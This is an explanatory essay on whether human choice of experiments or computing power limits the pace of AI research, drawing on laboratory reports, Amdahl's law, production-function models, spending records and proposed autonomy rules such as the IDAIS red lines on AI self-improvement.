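# Does human choice of experiments slow AI research?

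## What does it mean for humans to choose the experiments?

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, defines AI research and development as the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work, but AI systems now do much of it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. People still decide most of what the leading laboratories try, and researchers disagree about whether that slows the work.

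One view is that human choice is the main thing still slowing AI research. An AI system can write an experiment in an hour, but the result then waits until a person reads it and decides what to do next, so removing the person would speed up the whole cycle. The opposing view is that computing power sets the pace. Each experiment occupies chips for hours or weeks, and a laboratory has only so many chips, so experiments would still have to wait for chips even if they were chosen faster. The laboratories' own accounts give some support to both views. Anthropic warns that human review of code will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with Claude, but it also says that large-scale progress depends mostly on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments a company can run and how fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on the company's use of AI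 in its own research, lists computing power as a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles disappear.

The dispute matters for proposals to govern AI through autonomy rules, which allow AI to assist AI research only if people keep making certain decisions along the way. If human choice is what limits the speed of research, such a rule holds back AI self-improvement but also slows the laboratory's work. If computing power is the limit, the rule has little effect on either, and the case for it has to rest on something else, such as people knowing what their laboratory is building.

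### One experiment, from idea to adoption

AI research repeats a loop of choosing an experiment, coding it, running it, evaluating the result, and deciding what to try next. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), for example, is a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Human researchers devised it, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) used it as the standard of comparison in a test of AI systems' ability to invent. Suppose a laboratory did not have SDPO and had to find something like it.

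Somebody first has to notice that a model's failed attempts at, say, programming problems contain information that the current training method discards. At a leading laboratory in 2026, a person usually does this. OpenAI reports that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. When the company sorted the output of its agents (AI systems that work through a task over many steps, writing and running programs) by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Agents can propose training methods when asked, but in Owen and Bye's test their best efforts reached 15% of SDPO's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

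Next the idea has to become code, which involves a new rule for updating the model, changes to the training software, and a comparison run that keeps the old method. Agents do most of this, though their performance is uneven. Anthropic says that in engineering, people supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up to the September report, put the agents' unaided success rate at only 25% for one specialised kind of code, the software that runs trained models.

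Next, the team runs a small trial, training one small model with the new method and one with the old. In OpenAI's internal measurements, agents working alone succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of tasks that involved launching one. So a person will often have to help launch the run, and can then leave an agent to monitor it.

Evaluation begins by scoring both models on problems that neither saw in training. A computer can score programming problems by running tests on the code. Interpreting the scores takes more judgement, because the new method may have scored higher through luck, a flaw in the test, or an effect that disappears in larger models. Anthropic says people are still better than Claude at knowing which results to trust.

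If the result survives that scrutiny, the team repeats the experiment on a bigger model. The most expensive experiments are frontier-scale, nearly as large as the biggest current training runs. Laboratories pay for larger trials because results from small experiments do not always hold up. When Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety (roughly, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one), the agents found a method that worked well in the test setting but did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each. Its example of a task that calls for "taste" is the decision to scale up a training recipe.

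In the last step, adoption, engineers build the change into the core training run of the company's next model and watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. The new model then becomes the starting point for the next round of questions. OpenAI notes that a failure at any of these steps can hold up the entire loop. This is one reason why fast coding alone is weak evidence of fast research.

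According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated from Slack messages and other internal records that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5. At this level, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, the AI would find the problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and deploy it with no person involved. Anthropic found no area of its research at level 5. The 26% deserves some caution because it comes from a prototype index that the company used to measure itself.

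### The decisions that people keep

Human direction means that people decide which research questions to pursue and which experiments to run. They make these choices at three levels, which differ greatly in how often they come up and how much they matter.

Setting the research question is the broadest choice. In the example, someone decides that the team should work on learning from failed attempts and leave topics such as better training data to others. A team might make this choice a few times a year. Within that question, people pick experiments daily, deciding which model size to use, how much of the error message to show the model, and what to compare the result against. Approving the move to a larger run comes up less often, but a single approval can commit a large part of a laboratory's chips for weeks.

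A laboratory can let people make one of these choices and leave another to AI agents. In the Anthropic safety project just described, people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents designed every experiment. Humans therefore directed the research question but not the individual experiments.

Approving a result is also different from choosing the experiment. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on self-improving systems and sorts them by who or what validates each improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human "on the loop", an automatic signal such as a test suite validates each change, and people audit the outcomes and control what gets deployed. In a closed loop, no person reviews anything. Nearly all of the papers fall into the on-the-loop group, where a person can block a bad result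 without having chosen the experiment that produced it.

Chen and colleagues also divide setting research directions into two problems. One is verifying results, for which they rank automatic checks from strong (a formal proof) to weak (a model's opinion of its own work). The other, which comes earlier, is deciding what deserves evaluation, and their ranking doesn't help with that. For example, a test suite can show that a new training method beats the old one on programming problems, but not whether the method was worth a month of the team's time.

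### Chips, thinking and taste

Experiment compute is the computing power used for trial training runs and tests, as opposed to the final training run of a released model. Inference compute is the computing power used to run trained AI systems, including the agents that write the code and analyse the results. Laboratories now spend heavily on inference compute. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of it a day, at the prices the company charges customers, and OpenAI later put the figure for October at $2,400. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

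More inference compute lets AI agents think more about experiments, but it does not shorten a two-day training run unless the agents find a way to reduce the compute the run needs. An AI system that could choose its next experiment instantly would still have to wait two days for the result of the last one, unless it chose without that result.

Research taste is the skill of picking experiments worth running and reading their results correctly. Anthropic describes it as knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Taste matters because compute for experiments is scarce, whereas a laboratory with unlimited chips could try everything and keep what worked.

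### How human choice could slow the work

A hypothetical laboratory has enough chips to run 100 small trials a week if they are never idle. Human choice could slow the laboratory in three ways.

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 trials a week. Human choice of experiments could slow its research in three ways. First, chips could sit idle after a run ends while people decide what to run next. If this happens a fifth of the time, the laboratory completes only 80 trials. Second, people could specify too few experiments. If the staff can think up and define only 60 trials a week, the laboratory completes 60, however quickly they make decisions. Third, people could choose worse experiments than an AI would. If five of the 100 trials teach the laboratory something useful, but ten of an AI's choices would have, research goes at half the speed it could.

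The remedy depends on which of these is happening. A queue of approved experiments removes the waiting. Agents can fix the shortage by turning a rough idea into a dozen defined trials, and people can still set the question and reject trials they dislike. Neither remedy fixes poor selection, which requires better judgement from people or AI.

OpenAI has some indirect evidence on whether chips sit idle while researchers decide what to run. On August 7, 2026, the company put extra security restrictions on work with its Astra model. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. OpenAI concluded that computing power under new controls will move to other uses. This was one week at one company,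 and a security restriction differs from a delay while a researcher decides. Still, it suggests that a large laboratory has plenty of other work for its chips when one line of research stops. The replacement experiments were presumably ones the researchers had wanted less, so something may have been lost even though the chips were busy.

A shortage of ideas looks unlikely for now. Anthropic says its staff, working with highly capable models, have produced far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although the company points out that its computing power had also grown significantly. An idea still has to be turned into a defined experiment, but agents have taken over that sort of work.

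The two views disagree less about the remaining factor, selection, than they seem to. If computing power is the limit and every chip is always busy, human choice cannot slow research through waiting or a shortage of experiments. It can still slow research through poor picks, which do more harm when chips are scarce. But if people choose experiments better than the AI systems that would replace them, human choice speeds research up, and removing it would waste computing power.

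### A rule from 2024, and what it leaves open

The best-known autonomy rule predates most of these developments. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a list of "red lines" in Beijing. The participants, who included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The first item in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concerns AI systems that replicate or improve themselves. It rules out any system that could do either "without explicit human approval and assistance", and it applies to exact copies as well as to new systems "of similar or greater abilities".

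The statement does not define improvement. An agent that writes the code for an SDPO-like method is helping to create a more capable successor, but so, less directly, is an agent that fixes a bug in the training software. The statement also does not specify which decisions need approval. A laboratory where a director approves a research programme once a quarter could claim to comply, and so could one where a researcher approves every trial run, though the rule would hardly affect work at the first and might interrupt it every hour at the second. "Assistance" is even vaguer, since it may or may not include typing the request that starts an agent.

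IDAIS knew that the work was unfinished. It called for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them, and it placed the burden of proof on developers. Its later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* repeats that developers must demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines, which is hard to do while the central terms have no agreed meaning.

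People who accept the principle interpret it differently. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, supports laws to keep humans in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact", but worries about policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a disease. On that reading, agents could do nearly all of the work as long as people kept practical control of the company's research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies the IDAIS sentence to today's laboratories and sets a stricter requirement, arguing that approval without comprehension is meaningless. It points out that the "leads" level on Epoch AI's scale requires a person to approve the output but not to understand it. Under its proposal, independent auditors would select a piece of work,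 such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without AI help. If they failed, development of that piece would stop until they could.

Such an audit tests understanding after the fact and doesn't show who picked the experiment. A rule about choice would need its own definition, and some researchers doubt that a precise one would help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one respondent complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the runaway process that people fear.

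## When does a human step set the pace of research?

However a rule defines human choice, the delay it causes matters less when other steps in research are slow. If a person takes two days to pick an experiment that runs for two months, deciding faster hardly helps. But if the experiment runs for an hour, those two days are most of the wait.

### Amdahl's law and a 20-day experiment

Computer engineers faced the same problem in the 1960s, when some proposed making computers faster by running many processors in parallel. Amdahl (1967) objected that about 40% of the instructions in a typical job were data-management "housekeeping", which apparently had to run in sequence. He thought a purpose-built machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit the machine to five to seven times the speed of an ordinary one, however many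 processors it had.

Amdahl's paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the argument as a formula. Let s be the share of the original time that goes on work nobody can speed up, and p the share that goes on everything else, so that s + p = 1. If everything else becomes N times faster, then

speedup = 1 / (s + p/N)

However large N becomes, the speedup never exceeds 1/s.

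In a hypothetical research project, one pass through the loop takes 20 days. The table shows what happens when agents take over the coding, and then when the runs also become short.

| Days per experiment | Before agents | Fast coding | Fast coding and short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coding | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Running | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Evaluating | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 12.5 | 5.5 |
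| Total if choosing takes no time | 18 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Gain from removing choice | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.57 times |

Coding becomes 16 times faster, but it took only 40% of the cycle, so the whole cycle falls from 20 days to 12.5, a speedup of 1.6. Even instant coding would give a speedup of no more than 1.67. If an AI system also chose the next experiment instantly, the 12.5-day cycle would fall to 10.5 days, a further speedup of 1.19.

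The same two days of human choice matter more when runs are short. With one-day runs, removing those two days shortens the cycle from 5.5 days to 3.5, making it 1.57 times as fast. With a 60-day run, the cycle would be only 1.03 times as fast. So as agents speed up the other steps, human choice takes up a larger share of the cycle, but long training runs keep that share small.

People also do much of the evaluation, and a rule that required people to do both steps would slow research more than one that covered only the choice of experiments. Removing both human steps would shorten the 12.5-day cycle to 8.5 days (1.47 times as fast) and the 5.5-day cycle to 1.5 days (3.7 times as fast).

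### Delay and throughput

Gustafson objected to Amdahl's argument because people usually give a faster computer a bigger job rather than use it to do the same job sooner. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, his group had three programs in which sequential work took between 0.4% and 0.8% of the time. Amdahl's formula allows such programs speedups of roughly 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors. The group reported speedups of more than 1,000 after making the problems larger to suit the machine, because sequential work such as loading the program did not grow with them.

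When coding takes less effort, a laboratory can run more experiments at once instead of finishing each one sooner. Its speed can therefore be measured by delay, the time from an idea to its result, or by throughput, the number of experiments it completes in a week. Having people choose experiments can add to the delay without reducing throughput.

Suppose people specify 50 experiments a week and the chips can run 40. The chips are always busy, and the backlog grows by ten experiments a week. An AI system that specified 500 a week would only make the backlog longer. Then suppose the laboratory switches to experiments a tenth of the size, so the same chips can run 400 a week. People still specify 50, so the chips are idle seven-eighths of the time and human choice sets the pace. People can fix this by choosing experiments in batches. If each decision covers eight experiments, say one idea at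 two model sizes with four settings each, 50 decisions a week keep the chips fully busy again.

Faster coding also gives researchers time to choose more experiments. In the 20-day example, each experiment takes 12 days of their time if they do everything except the run, but only four once agents write the code. Staff who specified 50 experiments a week could then specify 150. That is far more than the chips can run if the experiments are large, though still too few to keep the chips busy if they are small.

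METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* also assumes that people move to the tasks AI cannot do. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and its researcher Thomas Kwa built the model. In the model, people work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so automating a share f of the tasks makes research labour 1/(1 − f) times as productive. Kwa estimated that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which would make research labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive. He describes the model's inputs as educated guesses.

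Delay can still matter when the chips are full. Suppose the chips can hold 16 of the eight-day runs at once, so two runs finish each day. With a 12.5-day cycle, the laboratory needs 25 projects to keep the chips busy, because at any moment 16 are running and the other nine are with people or coding agents. If choosing experiments took no time, 21 projects would be enough. The laboratory would still finish two runs a day, but it would have fewer projects and each would move 1.19 times as fast.

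A shorter delay between experiments helps more when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. A team testing 20 settings of the same method learns just as much by running them all at once. But a team tracking down why a training method fails needs each result before it can design the next test, so a shorter delay speeds up its work.

### Unlimited labour and fixed chips

Amdahl's law takes the eight-day run as given. But researchers with more time to think might get the same answer from a smaller run, or stop a failing run on its second day, so labour can replace some of the compute. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, examines how fast AI software could improve if AI researchers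 became unlimited while the stock of chips stayed the same. It uses a function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is compute and L is research labour, whether from people or AI. All three equal 1 at today's levels. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour.

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily labour and compute can replace each other. In a later note, Kwa (2026) illustrates the extremes with left and right shoes, which are complements because more left shoes are useless without more right ones, and butter and margarine, which are substitutes because more of either will do. Labour and compute are complements when ρ is negative, more strongly so the further it is below zero, and perfect substitutes when ρ is 1.

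Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. It can be calculated from ρ using σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of 0 corresponds to an elasticity of 1, and a ρ of −1 to 0.5.

If compute stays at 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the labour term disappears and the speed of progress, Y, approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights, α is one half and the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2, that is 2^5, or 32, so even unlimited labour would make progress at most 32 times as fast as today.

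| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ten times the labour, the full range of assumptions gives a pace between 1.8 and 3.2. The estimates differ widely only when labour grows by a factor of hundreds or more. People can therefore disagree sharply about where automated research would end up and still roughly agree about its first year or two.

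The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights, which Forethought treats as less important than ρ. With ρ = −0.2, equal weights give a ceiling of 32. Raising the weight on compute to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to about 6, and reducing it to 0.3 raises the ceiling to about 410. Equal weights are assumed for convenience, and nobody has measured the actual weights.

At ρ = −1, the CES formula becomes Amdahl's law, with α in place of s. In the 20-day example, runs take 40% of the cycle, so α is 0.4 and unlimited labour would make research 2.5 times as fast by cutting the cycle to the eight days that the run needs. Values between −1 and 0 describe a laboratory that can partly work around its chip shortage by reorganising its work. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a similar formula for research made up of many tasks, some done by machines and some by people.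 In his version, the slowest task alone sets the pace when ρ is minus infinity.

The formula also implies that if chips and AI labour became plentiful while only people were allowed to choose experiments, human choice would limit the pace of research. Jones and Tonetti (a different Jones) find this pattern in a model of automation across the whole economy. Even when fast-improving machines do most tasks, the tasks left to slowly improving human labour are "weak links" that limit output.

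There are good reasons to doubt any particular ceiling. Forethought points out that economists usually estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while a forecast of automated research applies the formula across several factors of ten. The estimates also cover additional workers but not workers who become smarter or think faster. And the number of experiments can grow while the number of chips stays fixed, because an algorithm that needs half the compute lets the same chips run twice as many trials at the same level of capability. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, which grow as the models grow. Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because its author finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, so the choice of ρ rests partly on an intuition about the ceiling it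 is used to calculate.

### What budgets can show

When ρ is 0, the CES formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, named after the two men who introduced it:

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

In a Cobb-Douglas model, adding labour can raise output without limit, but each doubling of labour multiplies output by the same modest factor. Kwa chose this form for METR's model partly because he expected the ratio of labour to compute to change by only 10 to 100 times over the relevant period. He put labour's exponent at roughly 0.12 to 0.35 of the sum of the labour and compute exponents. If that sum is 1, doubling research labour while compute stays fixed multiplies the speed of progress by 1.09 to 1.27.

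The exponents in this function are elasticities of output, which differ from the elasticity of substitution. An input's elasticity of output is the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1%. This elasticity is hard to observe directly because no laboratory has tested the effect of doubling its staff for a year while keeping its number of chips fixed.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way around this using spending records. Imagine a laboratory that spends $70 million on experiment compute and $30 million on researchers. If it spends well, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research as the last dollar spent on researchers, because otherwise the laboratory would shift money between them. Suppose also that increasing both by 1%, which costs $1 million, yields 1% more research. An extra $1 million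 then buys 1% more research whether it goes to compute or researchers. Employing 1% more researchers costs $300,000, so it yields 0.3% more research. Labour's elasticity is therefore 0.3, the same as its share of the budget.

The argument assumes that the laboratory chooses its inputs freely and well. If it wants more chips at the current price but cannot get them, an extra chip is worth more than it costs, and compute's share of the budget understates its importance. Cunningham and colleagues accept that firms may not optimise, but argue that budget shares still show what a firm believes an extra researcher or chip would add.

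A budget share also describes the effect of small changes only. Under the CES formula with equal weights and ρ = −1, labour's elasticity starts at 0.5. After a tenfold increase in labour it falls to 0.09, because the increase has already produced most of the gain that extra labour could bring. Jones reaches a similar result for machines. A small improvement in their capability speeds up research in proportion to their share of research spending, but the effect weakens as they improve and other tasks limit the gains.

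Salaries are a poor measure of the value of choosing experiments, because the same salary also pays for coding and meetings. A researcher's ten-minute decision can determine whether a month of chip time is wasted.

### Taste multiplied by throughput

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how AI will automate its own development, therefore treats research taste as a separate skill. Automating coding makes a project faster at carrying out experiments, while automating taste raises the value it gets from each one. The two combine by multiplication:

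research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

If twice as many of a laboratory's experiments prove useful, its research effort doubles without more chips. *TasteVal* (2026) tests AI systems' research taste by measuring how efficiently their proposed experiments use compute, compared with those of human experts.

Forethought's formula counts better judgement as part of labour, so its ceiling covers everything that smarter researchers could contribute. If a formula instead treats taste as a separate factor, with the ceiling applying only to throughput, better taste can still raise research effort after throughput has stopped growing. AI Futures Project expects further coding automation to matter less and less as experiment compute runs short, and expects better taste to drive most of any later acceleration.

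People who see computing power as the limit argue that the supply of chips caps how many experiments can be run, no matter who chooses them. Those who disagree can argue that human choice slows research in either of two ways: chips may sit idle while people decide what to run, or people may choose poor experiments.

The multiplication also shows how good an AI system's choices must be for a project to gain from handing over the decision. If a project has its own reserved chips and the 12.5-day cycle, removing the two days of human choice multiplies its throughput by 1.19. The project then gains only if the AI's experiments are worth more than 84% as much, on average, as the ones people would have chosen. With one-day runs, the threshold falls to 64%. In a laboratory whose chips are already fully used, throughput cannot rise, so the AI has to choose better than people do unless the shorter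 delay itself leads to better experiments.

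## What do spending and hiring records say about computing power as the limit?

If computing power limits the pace of AI research, companies should spend heavily on it, and adding researchers without adding chips should help little. Company filings, training logs and staff numbers provide a way to test both predictions without relying on anyone's opinion of what slows the work. The evidence for heavy spending is strong, but the evidence on extra researchers comes mainly from a single study, whose result reverses when one assumption about the size of experiments changes.

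### Where research compute goes

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs of various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models the company never released.

Both figures are rough. The spending total comes from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw, so the last quarter of the year was a projection. Journalists reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which raised the research figure to $2 billion. It then added the two categories because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

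Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of the total.

OpenAI might have been unusual, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both disclosed their research compute spending when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the number of calculations used to train each company's released models, then converted these to dollars using assumptions about chip speed, chip use and rental prices. Final training runs made up an estimated 22.6%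 of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train.

Two open projects have better records, because researchers could count chip-hours directly. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the computing power used for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million chip-hours, including failed runs, tests of different data mixtures and searches for good settings. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai built over nine months.

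| Developer or model | What the estimate measures | Share of final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Dollars, from press reports | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | Dollars, from company filings | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Dollars, from company filings | 12.3% |
| Olmo 3 | Chip-hours, excluding the generation of training data | 17.8% |
| Moshi | Chip-hours, from project logs | under 4% |

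In every case, finding out what to train cost at least three times as much as training it. Companies also keep buying more compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The company has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A company that had spare chips and too few ideas to test would have little reason to buy more compute.

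This is good evidence that experiments are expensive and that laboratories want more of them. It is weaker evidence that people's choices don't matter, because poor choices also increase spending. A laboratory that runs two useless experiments for every useful one will spend more on experiments than a laboratory with better judgement. Some of the money also pays for chips that sit idle. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Some of that waiting could be for a person to decide what to run next, but the spending figures don't show how much.

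Moshi's logs record 3,534 training runs, excluding work on its text model, and 13% of them used 89% of the compute. The smallest 42% used less than a day of one chip's time each and together made almost no difference to the total. The 13% amounts to about 460 runs in nine months, or roughly 12 a week, so people at Kyutai could have chosen all of them by making two or three decisions per working day. A frontier laboratory runs far more experiments, but it also has far more staff.

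More novel work seems to need more experiments. Developing Moshi's text model, a fairly standard component, took 6.5 times the compute of its final training run. López-Rauhut and colleagues put the ratio at about 40 for the main speech model, which worked in a new way. But the tokenizer, a more standard part that converts sound into units the model can process, took about 110 times the compute of its final run, so novelty isn't the whole explanation. Still, companies that follow should need fewer experiments than those that lead, since they can copy what worked. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

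OpenAI's 2024 figures also come from before AI agents did much of its research work. In July 2026, the company reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). The share must have started below 1%, and OpenAI didn't publish the level it reached. Still, chips that are running agents can't also run experiments. If OpenAI believed that extra labour was useless without extra experiments, it would have had little reason to give agents a larger share of that compute.

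### The cost of evaluation

Testing a model takes chips as well as people's attention. In the Moshi project, López-Rauhut and colleagues found that tests during training runs used 10% of the compute. Validation, a regular check on examples kept out of the training data, took 2.8%. Fuller evaluation took 7.2%, about a quarter of which was used to produce samples for people to judge. Another 11% went to safety analyses and ablation studies, in which researchers remove or change one part of a system to see whether it matters.

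Some of this spending is optional. Kyutai ran the fuller evaluations throughout training in case somebody later needed the results, and López-Rauhut and colleagues question whether that was necessary in addition to validation. Choosing evaluations more carefully could therefore free chips for other work, as could choosing experiments more carefully.

Longer answers make tests more expensive. During reinforcement learning, Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote answers that averaged more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Producing these answers took about eight times as long as the training step that used them, and Morrison and colleagues estimate that the training chips sat idle about 75% of the time because the answers weren't ready. Models also have to write answers when they are tested on a benchmark, a standard set of problems, so running one costs more when the answers are longer.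 Morrison and colleagues expect models that use tools and work through long tasks to write even more text, perhaps orders of magnitude more.

Long tests also add calendar time that more chips cannot remove. A laboratory can run 500 test problems side by side, but it must wait for the slowest one to get the full score. Suppose testing adds three days to the 12.5-day research cycle from the previous section. Removing the two days of human choice would then make the 15.5-day cycle 1.15 times as fast, compared with 1.19 times for the original cycle.

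### What wages and chip prices reveal

Spending shares show what companies buy at current prices. Economists find out how easily researchers could replace chips by looking at what companies do when prices change.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) did this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from 2014 to 2024 for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A laboratory that can easily substitute compute for people should therefore buy far more compute per employee. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, its compute per employee will stay the same whatever happens to prices.

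Assuming that each laboratory chooses the cheapest mix that gets its research done, the strength of this response is the elasticity of substitution, σ:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of a unit of compute and ln is the natural logarithm. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by a factor of 2^σ. It stays the same when σ is 0, doubles when σ is 1 and rises sixfold when σ is 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's main estimate. That estimate suggests that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

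The equation treats a unit of compute as equally useful to researchers in 2014 and 2024. But an experiment nearly as large as the biggest models of 2014 would be tiny beside those of 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input to research is the number of frontier-scale experiments a laboratory can run. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by the compute used for training models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. An elasticity below zero is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are perfect complements.

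A made-up laboratory shows how the same purchases can support both answers. At first it spends $10 million a year on researchers and $10 million on experiments. A frontier-scale experiment costs $1 million, so it runs ten a year. Some years later, its staff and wages are the same, and each calculation costs a tenth as much. But a frontier-scale experiment now needs 100 times as many calculations, so it costs $10 million. The laboratory now spends $100 million a year on experiments and still runs ten.

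The price of raw compute fell to a tenth of what it was, and the laboratory bought 100 times as much per researcher, which gives a σ of 2 because 10² is 100. The price of an experiment rose tenfold, and the laboratory ran exactly as many per researcher as before, which gives a σ of 0. The choice between these measures depends on whether researchers could have learned as much from smaller experiments, which spending records don't show.

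With the equal weights used in the previous section, multiplying research labour by ten while chips stay fixed makes progress about 4.6 times as fast if σ is 2.58, but no faster if σ is 0. In that case, even an AI system that made every decision instantly would add nothing, because the laboratory would still have to wait for more large experiments.

Whitfill and Wu also work out how σ affects self-sustaining acceleration. If σ is below 1 and chips stay fixed, extra AI labour eventually stops adding to research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each improvement made the next one so much easier that a fixed team of humans would produce the same acceleration, which they find implausible. If σ is above 1, AI labour can keep raising research effort, and acceleration is possible as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

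### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they had to guess much of the data. Their staff numbers include operations and product teams. DeepMind and OpenAI published reliable wage figures for some years, but for the rest Whitfill and Wu relied on job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They also had to guess which chips each company used.

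The weakest figure is research compute. A press report put OpenAI's spending on research at a third of its spending on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. The ratio apparently comes from the same $1 billion and $3 billion figures that Epoch AI later reinterpreted, concluding that most of the "training" money had also gone on experiments. Such an error would affect σ only if the true ratio changed, as it did at the Allen Institute for AI. Morrison and colleagues put development at about half of all compute for an earlier generation of models and at 82% for Olmo 3, so the ratio of development compute to final training compute rose from about 1 to 4.6.

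The fixed ratio between research and training compute most weakens the version with frontier-scale experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every laboratory can always run the same number of such experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. The ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits the data so closely, accounting for 98% of the variation.

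Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods:

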